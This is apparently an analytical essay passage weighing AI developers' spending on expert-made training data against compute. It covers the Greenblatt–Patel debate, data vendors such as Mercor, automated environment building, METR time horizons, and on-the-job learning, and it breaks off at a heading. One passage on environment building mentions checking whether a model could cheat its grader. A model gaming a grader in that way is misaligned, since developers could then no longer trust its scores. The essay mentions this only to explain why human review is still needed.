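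The $14 million is also hypothetical. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that MiniMax might have obtained its samples from another model, which would cost far less than $100 each. Their other case, SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations that they value at $60,000. The ratio of 167 to 1 is accurate for that project, but it leaves out pretraining and most of the research, which a small team gets for free when it fine-tunes an existing model.

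Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be growth in the vendors' combined revenue, because the whole industry's revenue would then have been little more than $20 million in 2023. They attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which was tiny in 2023, so they may have averaged the vendors' growth rates instead of comparing total sales.

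Kang's claim may still be true on its own terms, though. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. A developer that buys $1 billion of data a year still spends more on data than on its most expensive run.

The final run is a sensible comparison for estimating the cost of copying a model whose recipe is already known. Denain and Wu point out that a company following the leaders could skip much of the experimentation. Such a company could well spend more on data than on compute, unless it can take its data from the leaders' models too. But an estimate of what AI progress depends on has to include the experiments, because they produced the recipe.

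Some spending on research compute is also spending on data, because developers use compute to generate synthetic data. A developer that replaced half its expert-written tasks with model-written ones would appear to spend less on data and more on compute, even though the money still went toward training data.

The ratio also depends on which data costs are counted. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that paying people to write models' training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Developers did not pay this, so the estimate is relevant to what they owe writers rather than to what they spend.

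### Patel and Greenblatt on what buyers pay

Patel suspects that expert data underlies most recent AI progress, partly because of how much buyers pay for it. In the interview, he said companies had built an industry worth tens of billions of dollars to turn expert judgement into training material. Business Insider had just reported that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

Greenblatt asked how developers split their money between compute and data. Patel agreed that it goes overwhelmingly to compute, but said this is partly because compute is easier to scale up. After Greenblatt gave his ratio, Patel compared data to oil, which is about 1.5% of GDP although the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt accepted the comparison but said it contradicted Patel's argument, because if high spending shows what drives progress, then compute or employees matter far more than data.

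Greenblatt is right that Patel can't use large payments as evidence that data is important and then dismiss much larger payments for compute. The Mechanize report was also weak evidence, because Google was paying for engineers rather than data. But a ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't show that developers could manage without experts. As the oil crisis showed, a shortage of an input can do a lot of damage even if the input is a small share of spending.

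Patel said that compute is easier to scale. If vendors can't deliver enough good tasks, as Barber and Denain's interviewees said, the ratio partly reflects how hard data is to buy.

The contracts, however, suggest that compute is a tighter constraint than data. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion in total and can't cancel 70% of that amount. Data contracts often last three months. A company that expected good tasks to be its tightest constraint would presumably try to reserve the best vendors years ahead, as it does with data centres. It may have a good reason not to, since it doesn't know which tasks its models will still fail in two years. But compute can hardly be easy to scale if buyers have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to get it.

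Later in the conversation Patel made a better argument, which doesn't depend on prices. He said that making GPT-3.5 better at coding in 2022 without human experts would have been very difficult. Greenblatt thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems do much of the building. Both claims are about what would have happened with less expert work, and the severity of the bottleneck depends on that.

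### Greenblatt's $100 million counterfactual

In the interview, Greenblatt said that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. He then published a more precise estimate that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on paying human experts to label or make individual data points were fixed at about $100 million a year.

This claim is stronger than the one in the interview. Undoing two doublings would leave a quarter of current spending, while $100 million is only about a tenth of the $1 billion that Hovde estimates. Under Greenblatt's condition, spending would also stay at $100 million while everything else grew.

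The production function for data and compute shows what must be true for him to be right. If data stops growing while compute continues to grow, capability grows more slowly than if both grew, by a fraction equal to data's share of cost, with data valued at what another unit would now be worth to the developer. Suppose data starts at 5% of cost, close to Greenblatt's 20 to 1, and the developer cuts it by 90% and holds it there.

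| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown just after the cut | Slowdown once compute has grown tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 27% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% |

Greenblatt's claim holds indefinitely if the elasticity is 1 or more. At 0.7 it holds for a few years, since compute that doubles annually takes a little over three years to grow tenfold. At 0.5 it is wrong from the start. The table leaves out the one-time loss from the cut itself and the possibility that researchers find methods that need less data. Still, it shows that his claim is essentially that developers can replace experts' work fairly easily. He gives several reasons for believing this, but no one has measured it.

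One of his reasons is that spending on data is low compared with spending on researchers and especially on compute for experiments, and isn't growing that fast. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts support the claim that it is low. It has grown fast by ordinary standards, but probably not much faster than compute. He calls this his main argument, but it is the weakest of his reasons, because cost shares are a good guide only to small changes and a 90% cut is large.

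He also thinks that most labelling requires generally decent judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. But developers don't behave as if ordinary judgement were enough, since they pay for Mercor's experts, who earn roughly three times as much as the average American AI trainer. They might pay the premium because professionals are more careful, or because they know which tasks come up at work. A developer could test whether ordinary judgement is enough by having generalists and specialists write rubrics for the same legal tasks, training one copy of a model on each set, and asking senior lawyers to grade both models' work without knowing which was which.

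Another reason is that skills seem to transfer to fields where developers have bought few labels. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic doesn't appear to be hiring many mathematicians or cybersecurity experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. Outsiders can't easily verify this because the trade is so secretive. Mathematics and cybersecurity are also favourable cases, because a computer can often check whether a proof is valid or an attack worked. Progress there is weaker evidence about fields such as law, where someone has to judge the result.

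The remaining reason is that AI is unusually good at speeding up data production, so environments have improved mostly through better AI and research rather than more human work. If that is correct, it directly supports a high elasticity. Whether it is correct depends on how much of the work of building environments AI systems already do.

In the interview, Greenblatt outlined an experiment to test the whole claim. A developer would build two post-training pipelines, both with access to internet data. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model would use the best current methods and a tiny amount of work from human experts. In the other, it would use 2024 methods and a very large amount of expert work. Greenblatt expects the pipeline with current methods to do quite well. He cautions that Mythos might not be able to train a model more capable than itself, so the developer would have to choose carefully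 which model to train.

Greenblatt's two pipelines differ in both methods and data, so the experiment would be more useful with a third pipeline that uses current methods and plenty of expert work. Comparing it with the first would show what expert work adds today. This comparison would still measure a level of capability rather than a rate of progress. To test the 25%, a developer would have to repeat it for several generations of models, with the expert budget fixed in one line of models and growing in the other.

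The wording also leaves room for dispute. An engineer who writes a program that generates 500 spreadsheet tasks has not made 500 individual data points by hand. If that engineer's salary doesn't count towards the $100 million, a developer could continue much of its spending on environments without exceeding Greenblatt's cap, and progress would be less likely to slow.

### Buying data and doing research on data

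Greenblatt distinguishes paying people to make data from researching how to produce or select it. His example is OpenWebText and FineWeb, two public collections of web text for pretraining. He argues that FineWeb is better because researchers worked out how to filter the web, which they could do by running experiments, with almost no understanding of individual documents. The money for this kind of work goes to researchers and compute, not to Mercor or Surge.

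In September 2026, Patel published an experiment he had run with a college student, Jerry Han. He had told Greenblatt in August that they wanted to see how much recent progress had come from data and how much from algorithms. They looked only at pretraining.

1. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose a published model recipe, meaning an architecture with its training settings, and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.
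2. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts, with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 arithmetic operations.
3. They scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.
4. They calculated how much less computing a model with the newer text or recipe needed to match the score of one with the older.

At the largest budget, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The reduction factor from data improvements was 3.24 times the factor from model improvements.

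Patel describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But independent savings would multiply to about 44-fold over six years, while the newer text and recipe, measured together, saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the same period. At least on this test, a better recipe achieves some of what better text does.

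The models were also very small. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, 30,000 times the largest budget here. Patel thinks that careful filtering probably helps small models more because they have little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many improvements to recipes exist to keep very large training runs from failing, so their benefit doesn't appear in small runs. Both biases exaggerate the role of data. The benchmarks are also easy, and different text might work better for harder tests of coding or reasoning. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers and legal opinions, scored worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of its content comes up in general multiple-choice questions.

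Most of the collections are selections from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and the gains came from choosing better. The experiment did not test material written by paid experts, synthetic data or any other new source. It therefore supports the view that data matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether buying more data does. If anything, it helps Greenblatt's case, since he notes that automated researchers could make this kind of improvement themselves by training models on different selections and comparing the results. Better selection also has a limit that buying data doesn't, because the internet is finite and researchers can only filter the same pages so many times.

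People often blur this distinction when they cite spending as evidence. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that better data may explain much of the measured progress in AI software, meaning the fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. He cites, among other evidence, the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data-related costs. But most of the progress he reviews is in pretraining, where Patel's experiment found a large gain from data without any such purchases. Ho has better evidence for the importance of bought data, which is that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than new algorithms that work best at large scale. Even so, the better data could have come from experts, filtering or other models.

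Patel would like someone to estimate the value of data by comparing what developers spend on vendors with what they spend on compute and researchers. The objection Greenblatt raised in the interview would apply to that estimate. Patel also proposes measuring how much new high-quality data adds to a model's abilities in pretraining and in post-training, which would avoid the objection because it doesn't use spending.

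## How much of this work has already been automated?

Greenblatt's best argument that developers could manage with far less expert work is that AI systems already do much of the job of making training material. No developer or vendor publishes how much of that job AI does. But data firms have lost work to automation before, and the history shows what happened to spending.

### Earlier rounds of automation

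Developers of driverless cars were early buyers of labelled data. Their software learned to recognise pedestrians from images in which people had marked each one by hand. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) counts this job among the invisible labour behind today's AI. Models trained on such labels then began to make them. In 2023 Meta released Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures. People drew the first outlines with the model's help, and the time they needed fell from 34 seconds per outline to 14 as Meta retrained the model on their work. By the end the model ran without human help, and it drew more than 99% of the 1.1 billion outlines in the dataset Meta published.

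Scale grew by labeling images for driverless cars, then moved into chatbot data and took in around $1 billion in 2024. Appen did not make that change. Its annual revenue fell from about $447 million in 2021 to about $235 million in 2024, partly because Google, which had paid it about $83 million in 2023, ended its contract in early 2024. Appen's part-time workers also judged search results and transcribed speech, so its decline suggests that demand fell for simple annotation in general, not just for labeling street scenes. Developers spent far more on data in 2024 than in 2021, but they spent it on harder work from other firms.

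AI models took over the rating of chatbot answers even faster. Foody says this work boomed from 2020, when developers began paying crowds to write model replies and choose between them, and shifted towards experts around 2024. By then developers had a cheaper method, constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022. In this method, a model compares two answers against a written list of principles, and its choices replace a person's. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 generalist tutors, roughly a third of its annotation team, and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Scale also cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, but it had just lost customers over the Meta deal, so its cuts are poor evidence of automation.

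People still do some of the old work. Katya's second project at Mercor, according to 凤凰网, was to judge whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A crowd worker might have done the same thing in 2021 for a few dollars an hour, but the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45.

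Machines have taken over parts of expert annotation. Foody said at Sequoia Capital that models can learn mathematics without human graders and that computer security may need few of them, since one AI agent can attack a system while another defends it. Yet Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and he said growth was accelerating.

So total spending on human data kept rising each time machines took over a job. But these are only a few cases, and developers' budgets for everything else were rising too, which would have hidden a moderate fall in the need for people. In each case, professionals could also do something that models couldn't.

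### Why data for a mastered skill loses its value

A leading developer gains nothing from tasks that its newest model always passes. Developers further behind could still use them, but a model that already has the skills they teach can usually write similar tasks more cheaply. Foody conceded that a model worse than K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, "can definitely learn from tasks K3 is creating".

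Suppose experts wrote 10,000 spreadsheet tasks last year at $1,000 each, and an openly available model can now produce equivalent ones for $5 each, including checking. The $10 million dataset is still just as useful for training, but no other buyer would pay more than $50,000 for it. To earn another $10 million, the vendor has to find tasks that the best models still fail.

*The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) describes a project in which Mercor had 100 people look for mistakes that a leading AI agent made while using a software tool, and write rubrics for those mistakes. At first everyone could make the agent fail. Six months later only 20 of them could, and Foody admits that this supported the view that human data will become worthless. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person more than ten hours. The agent began to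 fail again, and all 100 people could contribute.

Foody concludes that people will have this work for as long as they can do some task that agents can't. He tells the story to sell the product, and it concerns one team and one unnamed model, but he seems to have little reason to invent the middle part, which weakens his case. In his account, the recovery also took more expert time. If the earlier tasks took an hour and the new ones ten, each useful failure now takes ten times as much expert time. The same 100 people would have to work far longer to supply the same number of tasks, which would raise Mercor's revenue.

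The next round will cost more again. Foody expects developers to want tasks that would take a person 100 hours, or even 1,000. At Mercor's October average of $110 an hour, one worked solution to a 1,000-hour task would cost $110,000. People who test models already face this problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, or over $20,000 a task, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Training tasks need not cost that much, because an expert can describe a long job and write criteria for it without doing it. But a buyer who wants proof that the job is possible will have to pay someone to finish it or trust a model's report that it has finished it.

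Foody also thinks models may fail at work that involves colleagues. People tell him that 60 or 70% of the tasks in their jobs require dealing with others, but he estimates that around 1% of tests measure this. If he is right, vendors won't run out of things to sell soon, although simulated colleagues are language models and don't earn wages.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If vendors had to lengthen their tasks at the same pace, and each hour of task length took as much expert time as before, expert hours would also have grown tenfold. Mercor's grew 2.1-fold in the year to October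 2026. The gap is about what one would expect if AI tools were doing a growing share of the work of building tasks, but one firm's hours can't settle the matter, and vendors may be selling fewer tasks or lengthening them more slowly than models improve.

### What models can build by themselves

Automation has gone furthest in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe the SWE-rebench pipeline, which starts from 450,000 pull requests, or changes that programmers proposed to public projects. Software filters out those with poor descriptions or no tests, a language model works out how to install each project, and a program checks that each task is sound. This leaves 21,336 usable tasks, a little under 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, which hosts most of these projects.

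A related method, SWE-smith, creates the bugs as well. A model inserts a subtle error into a working function or undoes a real improvement, or a program swaps the two branches of a condition. The pipeline keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test. A developer could run both methods on the same code, and Kourabi and Patel think the leading developers do something similar.

Neither requires paying an annotator, but both depend on code and tests that programmers wrote for other reasons. That supply is large but limited, which is why buyers pay for the private code of failed startups.

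Other researchers have done without even that. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method cited in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a model receives no outside problems. It writes short programs and uses them to create three kinds of problem for itself: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that explains a set of examples. Running the code gives the answers. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, improved its average score on mathematics tests by about 15 percentage points, although it had practised only on code.

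*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared such questions with human-written ones. One copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Another trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments, three like those in Absolute Zero and a fourth based on fuzzing, which means searching for inputs that make a program fail. Despite the smaller training set, the model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests and was more likely to solve a contest problem at least once in ten tries. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, had a lot left to learn from easy exercises, so a much stronger model might gain less.

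The cost of generating an environment has fallen to well under a dollar. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) had a model write environments around mechanisms with known solutions, so that a program can compute the right answer. It produced 3,300 environments, 2,200 for training and the rest for testing. About two thirds passed the checks at the first attempt, and each accepted environment cost one to three cents. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared several methods of having a model write agent tasks that are graded by tests. Each method had to write about 200 tasks to get 100 that passed verification, using between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, that is around 40 cents for each task that passed.

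*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) also builds its training environments without language models. Ordinary software creates a fictional world from a set of rules, and a logic program computes the answer to every question about it. An agent then practises searching for facts about fictional people, which it can't have memorised. The training produced capable search agents, and the software can generate unlimited new worlds at almost no cost.

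These prices are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the $200 to $2,000 that developers were paying for most tasks early in 2026. Some of the methods are newer than the price data, so buyers may not have had time to react. But developers probably bought the expensive tasks mainly because the cheap environments don't teach the same things. Every cheap environment has an answer that a computer can check, so these methods can generate endless logic puzzles and broken programs but no realistic disputes over a commercial lease.

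The models in these experiments are also small, and a weak model can learn a lot from material that a stronger one finds trivial. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to draw on, so for them automation depends on whether a model can write tasks that improve that same model, or at least choose them well. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) offers limited evidence that it can. After each stage of training, a model with 4 billion parameters read a summary of its own failures and chose the environment's settings for the next stage. Its choices worked better than carefully designed human schedules and the choices of much larger models from OpenAI and Google. But the environment was a grid game in which several agents must find their way without colliding, and the model adjusted the game's settings but did not write individual exercises.

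In professional work, models assist experts. In Mercor's legal environment, for example, they filled in documents that lawyers had outlined. Foody says experts also write rubrics much faster with a model's help, because they can ask it what happened in an attempt and where the attempt went wrong. He says vendors can now generate much of the world around a task, but the tasks themselves still "tend to require humans". Kourabi and Patel likewise found in January that people wrote most rubrics, though some startups, such as the LLM Data Company, were trying to get models to write them.

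Foody's explanation is that a model can't reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes. He guesses that Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, would get about half of them right. Criteria with that many errors would be useless for training. Suppose a model writes ten criteria for a legal memo and five reward things no lawyer would want. A good memo that meets four sound criteria and one bad one scores 5. A worse memo that meets two sound criteria and four bad ones scores 6, so training reinforces the worse memo.

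Foody earns his living from the people who write rubrics, and his "half" is a guess, but METR's November tests give him some independent support. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is close to designing an environment, since both need a task and a way of scoring it. METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers wanted evaluations that would tell them something new, which is a higher standard than a vendor applies to a routine spreadsheet exercise. The result is therefore compatible with models writing plenty of routine tasks, but it is evidence against their being able to open up new kinds of work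 alone.

Developers describe their own agents in similar terms. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Building an environment to a detailed specification is that sort of task. But people at OpenAI still decide what to work on and which results to pursue, and the agents' record is uneven. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported later OpenAI figures showing that agents succeed without help on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, pass 79% of checks on training runs, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

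### Mercor's bill for AI and its bill for people

Announcing new funding for the data firm Mercor in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that the company already spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. That ratio seems to indicate how far Mercor has automated itself, but it doesn't necessarily mean that AI does three quarters of the work.

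But the experts who make Mercor's data are contractors, not employees, and the company pays them about two thirds of its revenue. That share can be checked against Foody's figure of 2.5 million hours. If April and May were typical of the first five months of 2026, Mercor took in about $345 million in the second quarter. Two thirds of that, spread over 2.5 million hours, comes to $92 an hour, close to the $95 the company was advertising in July.

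At October's rate of $4 million a day, contractors receive about $1.46 billion a year. Mercor does not publish its salary bill, so the table uses three possible figures for it.

| Salaries per year (assumed) | Inference at three times that | Inference compared with contractor pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $150 million | 10% |
| $100 million | $300 million | 21% |
| $167 million | $500 million | 34% |

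The last row is roughly the most Mercor could spend on inference without using its investors' money. At a run rate of $2 billion, about $667 million is left after contractor pay, and if Mercor split all of it between salaries and inference in Foody's ratio, inference would get $500 million. So Mercor spends at least three times as much on people as on AI, and perhaps ten times as much.

Spending is a poor measure of how much of the work people and AI each do, though, because AI work is so cheap. The $110 that an expert earns in an hour would buy more than 7 million tokens at $15 per million, enough to generate and verify around 300 environments by the methods in *Envs-FORGE*. Even the lowest figure in the table could pay for a very large amount of AI work.

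It is also unclear what the models are doing. Foody writes that the spending pays for itself by making the company's team better at their jobs, which could mean writing software or checking deliveries. Some of it must go on recruitment, since an AI interviewer called Melvin questioned Katya by voice about her CV before she got any work. Other companies spend similar amounts on AI for their own staff. According to Udinmwen, some top AI researchers use coding agents that cost up to $23,000 a day, and that spending is unrelated to replacing annotators.

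Published quarterly figures for Mercor's inference spending per dollar of contractor pay would be a better indicator. If that spending rose from 20 cents to $1 while Mercor delivered more tasks, machines would clearly be taking over production. Foody's ratio could rise just as fast if Mercor hired few employees.

### Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that models would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, or three working days, before they could build good environments mostly by themselves, with people only making suggestions. He based this on his estimate that human engineers need a few days to make a high-quality environment of a new kind. He expected models to reach this level in about three years, in the second half of 2028, with substantial gains from partial automation before then.

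METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time, so it is always shorter. When Greenblatt wrote, the best public model on METR's chart was GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. tdo (2025) posted these figures from METR's report in *tdko's Shortform*.

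METR's November 2026 update gives public models 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, which is longer than most forecasts predicted. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Still, this does not meet Greenblatt's condition. If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, then 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%.

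Environment building also differs from METR's checkable tasks. Part of it is ordinary software work with tests, but someone also has to judge whether a task resembles real work and whether a model could cheat the grader. Results from inside AI companies may be a better guide to that judgment work. OpenAI's agents succeed on nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of about 3 hours, a ninth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a larger gap. He compares a popular extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, with data on real work released by OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, so the real 80% horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

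The next table shows when each measure would reach 24 hours at 80% success if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Starting point | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Reaches 24 hours at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's checkable tasks | 27 hours | about 5 hours | summer 2027 |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | about 3 hours | about 33 minutes | summer 2028 |
| Naam's estimate for OpenAI | | about 12 minutes | autumn 2028 |

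Models are about a year ahead of Greenblatt's guess on checkable tasks, but only roughly on his schedule on messier ones. Even that assumes they improve as fast on messy tasks as on METR's, an assumption Naam disputes. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Critics reply that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anybody, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead. METR's numbers are also uncertain. Its early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

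Greenblatt called his 80% threshold a guess, and it may be stricter than necessary. A developer can tolerate failed attempts at building an environment if it can recognise and discard them. *Envs-FORGE* discarded about half of what its models wrote, and what it kept still cost only cents apiece. With a perfect check for failures, a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each good environment, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25. At current computing prices, that difference hardly matters.

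The model's success rate matters a great deal when the check is imperfect. Suppose the check accepts every sound environment and catches 80% of the flawed ones. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, about one in 21 accepted environments is flawed. If it succeeds half the time, one in six is flawed, and the check would have to catch 95% of the flawed environments to get back to one in 21. So a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success may already be good enough to mass-produce software environments, where tests catch most failures. But a developer that wants environments for legal work would still have to pay lawyers to find the bad ones.

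## Does paying experts show that models cannot learn for themselves?

A developer that still pays lawyers to check legal tasks evidently has no model it trusts to check them. Some observers draw a much larger conclusion from payments like these. New employees learn a company's software by using it, without anyone first writing thousands of practice tasks for them. These observers argue that if AI models need such tasks, they lack the ability to learn that makes people useful, and AI that could do most jobs is still a long way off.

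The AI researcher Beren Millidge made one version of this argument in August 2025, when he compared the data industry to the building of expert systems. These programs, popular in the 1980s, applied rules that engineers had worked out by interviewing specialists. Today's experts instead supply worked examples, which developers train models to imitate. Millidge thought the effort this takes implies that models "still lack the critical core of learning" needed for general AI, and he came to expect general AI slightly later than before. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who debated Greenblatt, quotes Millidge with approval in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and goes further.

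### The argument step by step

Patel presents developers with a dilemma. Either models will soon learn on the job, which makes all the purchased skills pointless, or they won't, which means that general AI is not near. Written out with the steps he leaves implicit, the argument is:

1. Developers pay to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.
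2. A model that learned on the job as people do would pick up those skills by itself, so nobody would need to buy them.
3. Developers keep buying, so they do not expect to have such a model soon.
4. Developers know their own prospects, so such a model really is not near.
5. General AI, which Patel defines as systems able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, would have to learn on the job, so it is not near either.

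Millidge's claim is more modest, because it is mainly about what models lack today, and there is good evidence for it. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. But this evidence doesn't depend on what experts are paid. The spending is further evidence only if it shows how long models' weakness at learning will last. Patel's argument that it does needs three assumptions: that skills are worth buying only if they stay useful for a long time, that developers can foresee their own progress, and that they are not simply buying the skills a model needs to automate AI research, which might then solve the learning problem.

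### A purchase can pay for itself before it is obsolete

Buying data to teach models skills would be pointless only if models became able to learn those skills on the job before the data had earned back its cost. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion might spend $1 billion on data for office skills. If the improved model raises revenue by 2%, the extra $1 billion covers the cost within a year, even if the data is worthless after that.

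The 2% is an assumption, since no developer publishes how much a batch of data adds to its sales. Serving extra customers also costs money. The table shows how long the developer would need to recover $1 billion under different assumptions. Its last column uses $13 billion, the revenue OpenAI expected in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025).

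| Rise in revenue | Revenue of $50 billion | Revenue of $50 billion, half of the extra spent on serving customers | Revenue of $13 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 years | 4 years | almost 8 years |
| 2% | 1 year | 2 years | almost 4 years |
| 5% | 5 months | 10 months | 18 months |

Patel's argument is therefore weaker now than when he made it. A company with $13 billion in revenue could justify a billion-dollar purchase only if it raised sales a lot or stayed useful for several years, although the company could reasonably expect to grow. At today's revenues, the same purchase can be justified even if it raises sales only slightly and is useful only for a short time.

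Buying the data can make sense even if the developer isn't sure it will stay useful for a year. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model able to learn on the job will arrive in six months and make the data worthless. With a 2% rise on $50 billion, the data would earn $500 million if that model arrives and $2 billion over two years if it doesn't. The average is $1.25 billion, more than the purchase cost. A developer that didn't buy the data would also risk losing customers to a rival that did.

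Developers also knowingly buy material that their newer models will soon outgrow. In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that a developer could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, and noted that some would eventually become obsolete.

So the purchases are evidence that developers did not expect models to learn these skills on their own within a year or two. That would count against a forecast of general AI within months. But Patel was arguing with people who expected it within about five years, and a one-quarter contract is very weak evidence about their forecast.

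### Teaching a skill once, or once per customer

Patel considers the objection that developers might buy skills even if models could learn them on the job, because teaching a skill once during training is cheaper than having the model learn it again for every customer. Suppose training a model to use a spreadsheet program well costs $20 million, and a model without that training could learn it at each workplace for $5,000 in computing and staff time. With 10,000 business customers, learning on the job would cost $50 million, so the developer would save $30 million by buying the training, even though its model could have learned without it.

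This example assumes that each copy of the model must learn separately. If copies could pool what they learned, the developer would need only one customer's $5,000, and the $20 million would be wasted. Patel himself regards this ability as one of the great advantages that general AI would have over people. The objection therefore holds only for models that can learn like people but cannot share what they learn. Even if copies could share, developers might still have to make such purchases if customers refused to let other companies benefit from what models learned in their offices.

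Patel accepts that it makes sense to build fluency with browsers and other common tools into models, but he argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or situation. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. But the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and the next laboratory would need its own. Patel thinks people are valuable because nobody has to build a training procedure for every small part of their work.

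In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel gives an example of how limited the alternatives are. The coding tool Cursor has a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns continually from whether users accept its suggestions. But it learns the same thing for everyone, using more than 400 million requests a day. Patel knows of no product that learns different things for different users. One person's sessions contain too little data for current training methods to do this.

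This is a good argument that today's models can't fully replace employees, but it weakens his case from spending. Vendors mostly sell developers training in skills that many customers need, because a developer has no use for 10,000 tasks about one laboratory's slides. Such widely needed skills may be worth buying even for a model that could learn them on the job. Skills specific to one workplace would show whether a model can learn on the job, but developers hardly buy them. Models' performance in workplaces is therefore better evidence than spending of how well they learn those skills.

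Ryan Greenblatt offered some evidence of this kind in the August 2026 interview. He thinks a current model can understand an unfamiliar code base after about an hour as well as a programmer who has worked on it for a few weeks. The model does not improve much beyond that, and it understands the code far less well than someone who has worked on it for two years. He guessed that Anthropic's models of 2024 and early 2025 could match only about a day of human experience. These are one user's impressions rather than measurements, and the model forgets what it learned once the session ends. But if they are roughly right, models have become much better at learning within a session while spending on experts has soared.

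### What a consultant's skills have to do with AI research

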